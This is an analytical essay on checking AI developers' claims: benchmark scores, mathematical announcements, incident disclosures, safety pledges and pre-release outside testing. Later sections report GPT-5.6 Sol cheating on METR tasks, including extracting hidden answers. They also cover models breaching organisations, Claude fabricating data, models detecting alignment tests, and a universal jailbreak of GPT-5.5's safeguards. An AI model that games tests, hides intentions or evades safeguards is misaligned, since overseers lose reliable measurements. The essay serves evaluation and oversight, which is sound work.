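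OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections so that users could compare models fairly. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by last-minute changes, but he wants companies to explain them. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that Astra's system card did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

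The largest changes did not last. Astra's hallucination rate went back to 4.2% within a day. Fable 5.1's mathematics score rose to 83% and is now back at 87.8% in OpenAI's table. Sol's ExploitBench score is back at 5.5%, after OpenAI said that the higher figure came from a reasoning level it does not sell. The changes that remain include a 0.2-point gain for Astra on a coding test and larger gains for the two Anthropic models on HealthBench Professional. This is hard to reconcile with a deliberate attempt to flatter Astra, but it raises a doubt about OpenAI's competence, because it suggests that the company checked its numbers poorly before publishing them.

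Some of the swings are also less significant than they look. The three mathematics scores for Fable 5.1 match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41, so a fall of almost ten percentage points could mean that the model solved four fewer problems.

### When the scores agree

Epoch reports a score of 97.6% for Astra on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and OpenAI's headline gives the same number rounded to 98%. The tier has about 41 problems, so two separate runs could easily get the same score by each missing one. But both organisations may have reported the same run, in which case the match shows only that OpenAI repeated the result accurately.

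Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on a computer's command line, is a better example of two separate measurements. OpenAI reports a score of 57.9% for Astra, while Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of many models, measured 60%. OpenAI's rival Anthropic also published 57.9%. Anthropic may have copied OpenAI's figure, since the two are identical, but a rival has little reason to repeat a score it believes is inflated.

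OpenAI has also reported an outside result that was unfavorable to it. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1, according to TNW. OpenAI's launch table includes these results, with Astra at 61.2 and Fable 5.1 at 65.7. On Artificial Analysis's separate coding index, Fable 5.1 leads with 70, according to TNW. OpenAI's table has no score for Fable 5.1 on that index, possibly only because the score was not ready in time.

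### How far DeepSeek V4 trails the frontier

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V4 in April 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so outsiders can test exactly the model the company describes. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company put V4 about 3 to 6 months behind the best models on standard reasoning benchmarks. It based this estimate on V4 beating GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but falling slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Based on those models' release dates, the lag would be 2 to 5 months, so DeepSeek's estimate was slightly cautious.

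The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which belongs to the US Department of Commerce, estimated a lag of about 8 months. It gave V4 nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results with a method from school testing, called item response theory. The method treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then

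P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted the results, and scaled them so that a lead of 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 points and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 999, so Opus 4.6 should succeed about three-quarters of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

On most of the nine tests, the two models were close. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one science test, and trailed it by one point on the other science test. Its overall score was lower mainly because of three tests:

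| Test | What the model does | V4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solves difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewrites software in another programming language | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Solves abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% |

CAISI weighted each field equally, and the hacking and puzzle tests were each the only test in their field. These three tests therefore carry half the total weight of the nine.

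Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object to all three. CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from only part of the test, keeps PortBench private, and scored the puzzles differently from the public leaderboard. They also argue that CAISI's simple harness held back every model, since developers train models to work in more elaborate ones. (The two disagree about the answer. Brand thinks open-weight models are close to the best closed ones, while Lambert thinks the gap is larger.)

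CAISI's method has some protection against bias. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it gave the models the same harness and computing budgets. It also reran GPQA Diamond, a science test, to check that it had set V4 up properly, and got 90%. DeepSeek's own figure was 90.1%, according to the newsletter *Model Drop*. On SWE-bench Verified, however, CAISI got 74% and DeepSeek reported 80.6%. CAISI attributes its generally low scores on that test to its instructions, harness and budget, so the difference is only weak evidence that DeepSeek inflated its score.

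V4's poor results on PortBench and the ARC puzzles are more informative, because DeepSeek had not seen the questions and so could not have trained on them. The results fit the suspicion that V4 was trained on material similar to the public tests. Alternatively, V4 may just be worse at these kinds of tasks, and CAISI's data cannot separate the two explanations.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4 only on cybersecurity. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4 matched a model 5 months older on 70 short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is 7 months older and was not the best model of its time at this work. AISI gives long simulated attacks less weight because it has few of them, and says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight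 models slightly.

Epoch AI measures the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Neither average measures V4 alone. The gap also depends on the subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity.

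| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 on standard reasoning benchmarks | About 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | V4 on short cybersecurity tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | V4 on a long simulated attack | Worse than a model 7 months older |
| Epoch AI | Leading open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

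DeepSeek's estimate was fairly accurate for reasoning, the only ability it covered. It would have been too optimistic as an estimate of the model's general abilities, particularly on long tasks. DeepSeek did disclose that V4 was "slightly worse" than the best closed models as an agent, but the gap on PortBench was more than slight, at 44% against 60%.

CAISI has an interest in the result, since a finding that Chinese models are well behind suits the US government. But its assessment of a later Chinese model is evidence against a simple bias. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of 6 months. AISI estimated the same model's lag at 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity alone.

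### How many reports include outside measurements

Calculating a typical correction for developers' scores, like the ratio Cochrane calculated for drug trials, would require many cases in which a developer and an outsider ran the same test on the same model. Developers' own documents contain few such cases. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, and only eight included any third-party evaluation.

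The scores that developers report for rival models are often second-hand too. In 22 of the 40 reports, some or all of these scores came from other reports. Only eight reports came from teams that reran the rival models under one set-up, as the French company Mistral did for Mistral 7B. A team can't always run a competitor's model, so it sometimes has to copy scores, but readers need to know which ones are copied.

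DeepSeek's September report on a newer model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), claims that the model beat Claude Opus 5 on the coding test DeepSWE, by 74.2% to 74.0%. OpenAI's launch table lists Opus 5 at 73.7% on the same test, and its figure for Sol is also 0.3 points below DeepSeek's figure for Sol. The two companies may have copied from one leaderboard at different times. The comparison establishes little, because DeepSeek's 0.2-point lead is smaller than the difference between the two published scores for Opus 5.

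## Announcements, incident disclosures and promises checked against what followed

Outsiders can settle a dispute over a benchmark score by rerunning the test. They usually have to wait longer to learn whether a claimed discovery is real or whether a company will keep a promise. The outcome then becomes part of the developer's track record. For each case, an analyst should note what the company claimed and when, what people found out later, and what the company did about it.

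### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks which are still open. In October 2025 another mathematician, Mark Sellke, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had found answers to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts.

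Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil's post came down, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised, according to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

Sellke's wording was accurate. Weil, a more senior colleague, introduced the error when he retold the story, so even a developer's statement about its own model can be hearsay. Nothing suggests that Weil lied, but he could have avoided the mistake by asking Bloom what "open" meant. An accurate announcement would still have been good publicity, since Bloom thought GPT-5's skill at searching the literature was itself impressive.

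### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI made a much larger claim on 8 September 2026, when it announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an unreleased system had proved that a smooth fluid flow can develop a singularity in a finite time. A singularity is a point where the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, break down. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether this could happen, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer.

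Up to 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for about 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The announcement contained at least three separate claims, and their outcomes have differed.

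The claim about the theorem has held up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians it spoke to believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. One said that the paper "is not written for humans".

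Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the real problem. In late November, the article listed only one of the seven Clay problems, the Poincaré conjecture, as solved. Review of a major result can take years, so the list is not evidence against the proof.

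OpenAI described its code as a formalization of the results in its written paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two differ. In one step, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the code uses a different calculation to prove a weaker bound that needs five.

They show why this matters with a school-level example. Take the polynomial

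p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

and the claim that p(x) is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. (At x = 0 the false version gives −1, but the real value is 1.) The model silently corrected the factors and returned a valid Lean proof. The computer's approval was therefore good evidence for the theorem and no evidence at all for the argument that the user had written.

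Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the theorem is probably true, but the 166-page written proof needs the same checking as any other paper.

**Independence of the work.** Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster said that OpenAI's effort began only after news of their work reached the company. OpenAI similarly said that it started after hearing rumours on 1 September. Willison (2026) quotes both accounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

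Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those drafts. He said the company told him that the model "did not look up user data" but did not answer the question about training. OpenAI has since said that its staff and agents saw none of the pair's work before its publication. According to The Pioneer, it also said it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. That admission is more useful than the denial, because it goes against OpenAI's interest and because a model can be trained on a file without looking it up. Nobody outside the company can check either statement.

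### The 722 manuscripts

In September OpenAI also said that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it didn't name them. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

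Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's account that an internal audit found them. *Scientific American* reported that outside experts detected the error, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The difference matters to an analyst because an internal audit, even a day late, would be evidence that OpenAI checks its work.

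Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that rate reflects only the errors that someone had found. Most of the manuscripts have had little outside scrutiny. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field, thought seven relevant, and found that Lean had verified only one, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Infobae also reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or repairable, but with some errors, possibly serious ones.

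OpenAI had called the manuscripts raw research data and warned readers that results without a Lean proof might be wrong. The withdrawals therefore don't contradict what it said in October, although they count against the individual papers.

The September claim of more than 100 solved problems now looks plausible. If each of the 372 families has one main result, 42% of them would be about 156, which is enough, provided that the code states the right problems and nobody had solved them before. (The second condition is the one that Weil overlooked in the Erdős case.)

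OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 problems gives 9%, but this isn't a success rate, because one family may settle several problems and OpenAI may have left out correct but minor answers. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

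The company responded to some of the complaints about its September announcements. It helped set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians, though the group has not endorsed the findings. The October release included the number of problems attempted, estimates of the computing power and summaries of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts or the model's name.

Three weeks later, on 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had put Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, on a firm mathematical footing. This would be the first half of another Clay problem. OpenAI was again secretive, keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five outside physicists it had convened examined the claim. On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied that the Lean code matched the problem, though they did not claim to understand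 the written proof fully, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

The physics blogger Peter Woit read the material after the committee later released it. OpenAI had presented part of the work as a completion of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls that description "simply fraudulent" because he found no Higgs field in that part, and the Standard Model requires one. He also denies that the rest solves half of the Clay problem. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, had earlier called the result a "very important milestone". Woit's harshest criticism is of how OpenAI described the work, so he and Witten are not quite answering the same question. For about a month, outsiders had nothing to check that description against.

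### Anthropic's claims in biology

Anthropic has made similar announcements about biology. In August 2026 it said that Claude had designed binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that, across 15 targets, more than 20% of the designs worked, with success rates for individual targets ranging from 0% to 90%. Anthropic puts the usual rate in the field at 10 to 15%. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*.

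Anthropic would find it hard to misstate the result, since either of the outside firms that ran the tests could contradict it. The comparison with the rest of the field is weaker because success varies from 0% to 90% between targets, so the average depends heavily on which 15 the company picks. Anthropic says it chose many of them because other groups had already published results on them, which at least lets readers compare target by target.

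In September Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts can be true, because "helped" can mean anything from making a minor suggestion to supplying the central idea.

The disagreement there is over credit, as it was with the Erdős problems and partly with Navier–Stokes. For a claimed discovery, an analyst should therefore record separately whether the result is right and whether the model did what the company said it did. A Lean proof or a laboratory test can establish only the first.

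### An espionage report without technical evidence

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used the company's coding tool against roughly 30 organisations. It said its model had done 80 to 90% of the work. Security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file signatures, which other defenders could use to look for the same attackers.

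Anthropic said that it had notified affected organisations and the authorities. They could confirm or deny parts of the story, but victims of espionage often prefer to stay quiet. Anthropic's announcement originally said that the model made thousands of requests per second during the attack, which was far too high. The next day, the company changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second, and marked the correction.

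Anthropic admitted in the report that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data, including login details that did not work. A company that had invented the campaign as an advertisement would have had little reason to include such unflattering details. Anthropic later repeated the main claim in its share prospectus, where a false statement could cost it money. The claims still need a second source, especially the attribution to the Chinese state, which rests on evidence about user accounts that only Anthropic holds.

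### Who disclosed an incident first

An analyst assessing a security incident needs three dates: when it happened, when the developer noticed, and when the public heard. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April. The public heard about the earliest tests three to four months after they happened. Anthropic was slow to disclose if it knew in April, but if it found out in July, it disclosed quickly after monitoring its models poorly.

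OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim. Google confirmed intrusions involving its Gemini models only after a press report.

A company that discloses an incident before anyone else knows about it makes a statement fully against its own interest. Confirming a published story harms the company much less, because most of the damage has already happened. Google's confirmation is good evidence that the intrusions took place, but little evidence of whether Google would have disclosed them unprompted.

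### Promises that changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models by AI Safety Level (ASL) and requires stronger protections at each higher level. In September 2023 the company committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the promised definition was missing.

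Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had been more specific, because it also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is nearing the threshold. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website didn't mention that the company had removed the commitment, though a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did.

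Anthropic partly kept the promise and withdrew the rest before it fell due. The company stressed that its board must approve changes to the policy. Board approval makes a careless change less likely, but the board is part of the company that made the promise.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a more important pledge, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new policy no longer commits the company to pause when a competitor is close behind. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers carried on. The argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and gained some credit for it.

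Two other cases concern system cards. Google and other companies had told the White House they would publish reports for all significant new public models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety information weeks later. It said the release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said it was not a frontier model.

Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* notes that the White House commitment may not have required a report on the day of release, so Google may not have broken it. But the public could use the model for weeks without knowing whether Google had tested it for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's explanation has a different weakness, because if the company decides which models count as frontier models, it can excuse itself from publishing a card whenever it likes.

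Weil's statement about the Erdős problems was false when he made it, whereas Anthropic's pledge to pause may have accurately described its intentions in 2023. Dropping the pledge is therefore mainly a reason to doubt the company's other pledges.

An analyst should also record how the company made the change. Announcing a change prominently before the promise falls due gives customers and regulators a chance to react, while editing the text after a missed deadline does not. If a company says it is complying with its policy when it isn't, the analyst should count that with its other false statements of fact. The number of changes means little by itself, because a company that never promised to pause has no such pledge to drop.

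### From cases to a rate

Before calculating anything, the analyst has to decide what counts as one claim and which claims to leave out. Some of the cases above show the difficulty:

| Statement | Outcome by December 2026 | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten unsolved Erdős problems | False, and withdrawn | One failure |
| OpenAI's system settled the Navier–Stokes problem | The Lean check supports it; review continues | Provisional success |
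| The Lean code formalises the written paper | Partly wrong | Failure, unless the analyst allows half marks |
| OpenAI's staff and agents did not see Buckmaster's work | Outsiders cannot check | Leave out |
| Results in the three withdrawn manuscripts | Invalid | One failure, because they share one error |
| Anthropic will define ASL-4 by the time it reaches ASL-3 | Changed before it fell due | Record with promises |

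Now suppose that an invented developer has made ten claims of the same type that outsiders have checked, and that eight held up. The obvious estimate of its reliability is 80%. But ten cases are few, and Bayes' theorem shows how few. Let r be the developer's true rate of correct claims. A reader who knows nothing else can begin with a uniform prior, which treats every value of r from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After eight successes and two failures, the probability of each value is proportional to

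r⁸ × (1 − r)²

The average of this distribution is

(8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 75%

and the middle 95% of it runs from 48% to 94%. The developer could be little better than a coin toss, or it could be right nearly every time. With 80 successes out of 100, the estimate rises to 79% and the range narrows to about 71% to 87%.

The prior matters when there are few cases. If earlier experience suggests that developers are right about 90% of the time on this type of claim, the analyst might count that experience as ten extra cases, nine of them successes. Adding these to a record of eight successes in ten cases gives an estimate of 17 out of 20, or 85%. With no cases, the uniform prior gives 50%, but the developer's letter grade should still be F, meaning that its reliability cannot be judged.

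The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which is why the three withdrawn manuscripts count as one failure.

### Why the cases that make the news mislead

Wrong claims are more newsworthy than right ones, so a list built from press reports will overrepresent false claims. Suppose a developer makes 180 true and 20 false checkable claims, and journalists write about 10% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. An analyst who collects the stories finds 18 true claims and 12 false ones, and concludes that the developer is right 60% of the time, when the real figure is 90%.

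In this example, a false claim is six times as likely as a true one to attract a story. An analyst who knew this could easily correct the error by multiplying the ratio in the stories, 1.5 true claims for every false one, by six to get the correct ratio of nine to one. In practice nobody knows the multiplier, and it probably differs between companies.

Other kinds of selection make developers look better than they are. Outsiders rarely discover false statements about internal practice, so few are counted as failures. Developers also choose which successes to announce, as OpenAI did when it published only the results it thought significant.

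An early count of claims will also be too harsh on developers if false claims tend to be settled sooner than true ones. Bloom could refute the Erdős claim almost at once because he knew what his own website meant, but confirming the Navier–Stokes proof may take years.

Some claims are too new to count. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. On 22 November, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof. On 25 November, the same newspaper said that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the code states the hypothesis correctly. Both reports could be right, because a specialist might have checked that the code runs without checking what it proves.

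The best protection is to choose claims before knowing how they turned out. An analyst could list every checkable statement in one system card, or every announcement from one quarter, and follow them all for a year. For the 722 manuscripts, mathematicians could pick 50 at random and check those thoroughly. If three of the 50 contained a fatal error, the estimated overall rate under the uniform prior would be about 8%, with a range calculated as before. Buzzard's 30 manuscripts can't be used this way, because he picked them by subject and reported how relevant they were, not how many were correct.

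## Outside tests of models before release

A developer's track record builds up over years, but customers and officials often have to judge a new model within days. Outside testers can check some of the developer's claims by measuring the model themselves before the public gets access. The developer still decides whether the test happens and supplies most of what the testers need.

### How a developer arranges a test

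Outside testing usually begins with an invitation from the developer, because nobody can test a closed model before release unless its developer agrees. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese open-weight models, which outsiders can test without an invitation.

The developer then chooses which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in its training) to give the testers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. An early checkpoint gives testers more time, but their results may not hold for the released model.

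Testers measuring what a model can do need a version with the safeguards off, so that it won't refuse, while testers of the safeguards need the version that customers will get. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), groups that tested for cyber and biological dangers had both versions. Some testers can also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, have had this access in their OpenAI tests since GPT-5.

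Developers publish less about how much time the testers had. For GPT-5, METR shared an interim report with OpenAI on 1 August 2025, according to METR's Lucas Sato, and published its evaluation six days later. That left little time to repeat a test if the interim findings had been alarming.

Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI's standard terms require its written approval before testers publish. Until a model is public, the results testers produce with it also count as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's review changed none of the conclusions in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR also warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.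 As with drug trials, readers don't know whether other tests went unpublished.

OpenAI offers to pay its testers and says payment never depends on the result. METR takes no payment, though it uses free access to the companies' models.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, as Epoch AI recounts. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating.

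AISI had tested Mythos Preview before release. One of its tests, like the one it gave DeepSeek V4, simulates a 20-hour, 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. On separate expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

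These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was a large advance. Three successes in ten attempts prove that it can complete the attack, but its success rate is uncertain. The uniform prior used earlier gives an average of 33% and a range of about 11% to 61%.

The results are weaker support for the claim that critical software was in danger. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. (OpenAI did release GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so the quiet launch says little about what the model could do without them.)

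### Why a failed attempt proves less than a success

Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other simulation, based on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the simulation. AISI later received a newer checkpoint that completed both simulations, and The Decoder reports that it solved the industrial one in 3 of 10 attempts. The first result was accurate for the version AISI had at the time, but readers would have been wrong to treat it as a limit on Mythos in general.

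One genuine success shows that a model has an ability. A failure may only mean that the testers tried too few times. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, the chance that it fails ten in a row is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

The testers may also have used a poor harness or too small a computing budget. AISI allowed 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's simulations by up to 59%. It advises testers to call a score a lower bound if it is still rising when the budget runs out.

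Bayes' theorem shows how differently the two outcomes should affect belief. Suppose an analyst thinks it an even bet whether a model has some dangerous ability. In this invented case, a test would reveal the ability 60% of the time if the model had it, and never if it didn't. One success then raises the probability from 50% to 100%. One failure lowers it to

P(ability | failure) = (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 29%

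If a second tester also fails, the probability falls to 14%, but only if the two tests are independent. Two teams that use the same checkpoint and the same weak harness are likely to miss the same things.

An outside tester can use a few successful runs to confirm a developer's claim that its model is capable, but a claim that the model is not dangerous only becomes more probable as better testers try harder to disprove it and fail. An analyst who treats the two claims as equally well supported because "outside experts tested the model" will trust the reassuring one too much.

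### GPT-5.5 and the unverified fix

A developer's claim that its safeguards work is also hard to confirm, because it means that no practical attack will get past them. In April 2026, AISI tested the safeguards meant to keep GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI provided for the test.

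OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI to retest had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify the final set-up. OpenAI disclosed all of this in its system card for GPT-5.5. It added that the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak that other outside testers had found and verified. This is useful evidence that the known attacks no longer worked, but it doesn't show how long AISI's experts would have needed to find a new one.

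Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that companies have no obligation to listen to their testers. It accepts that the updated safeguards may be robust and that OpenAI has other protections, such as banning suspicious accounts.

OpenAI's report of the failure deserves a higher grade than its claim to have fixed it. The report is an admission against the company's interest, and the people who found the failure could contradict a false version. The claim of a fix favours the company, and AISI tried to check it but couldn't. Readers can't judge from either statement whether OpenAI's safeguards are worse than a competitor's, because the six-hour figure means little without a similar one for the competitor.

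Testers and officials may influence a release even if they can't stop it. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the US government before launch. The government asked OpenAI to start with a limited release, and OpenAI released the model first to a small group of trusted partners, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that successes can also mislead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time.

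Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
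| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, and each method has a fault. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

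Other models besides Sol have this problem. METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, then about 6 after human reviewers excluded the successes that came from cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. So a success proves an ability only if someone has checked how the model achieved it.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" capability threshold for self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion is reasonable but only partly independent of OpenAI, so an analyst shouldn't count it as a full second source.

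Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. OpenAI also acknowledges cheating and fabricated research results in its system card, as R&D World notes. METR found the openness of this misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had shared internal incidents with METR and had avoided training the model against its chain of thought, which could have taught it to hide its intentions. METR says it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A table ranking developers by detected cheating could reward those with the worst monitoring.

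### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for alignment tests, which are meant to show whether a model will deceive or sabotage its users. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave well only for that reason.

Apollo Research measured how often GPT-5.5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. It found moderate or stronger signs of this in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. These figures include only suspicions stated in the reasoning, so the real rates could be higher.

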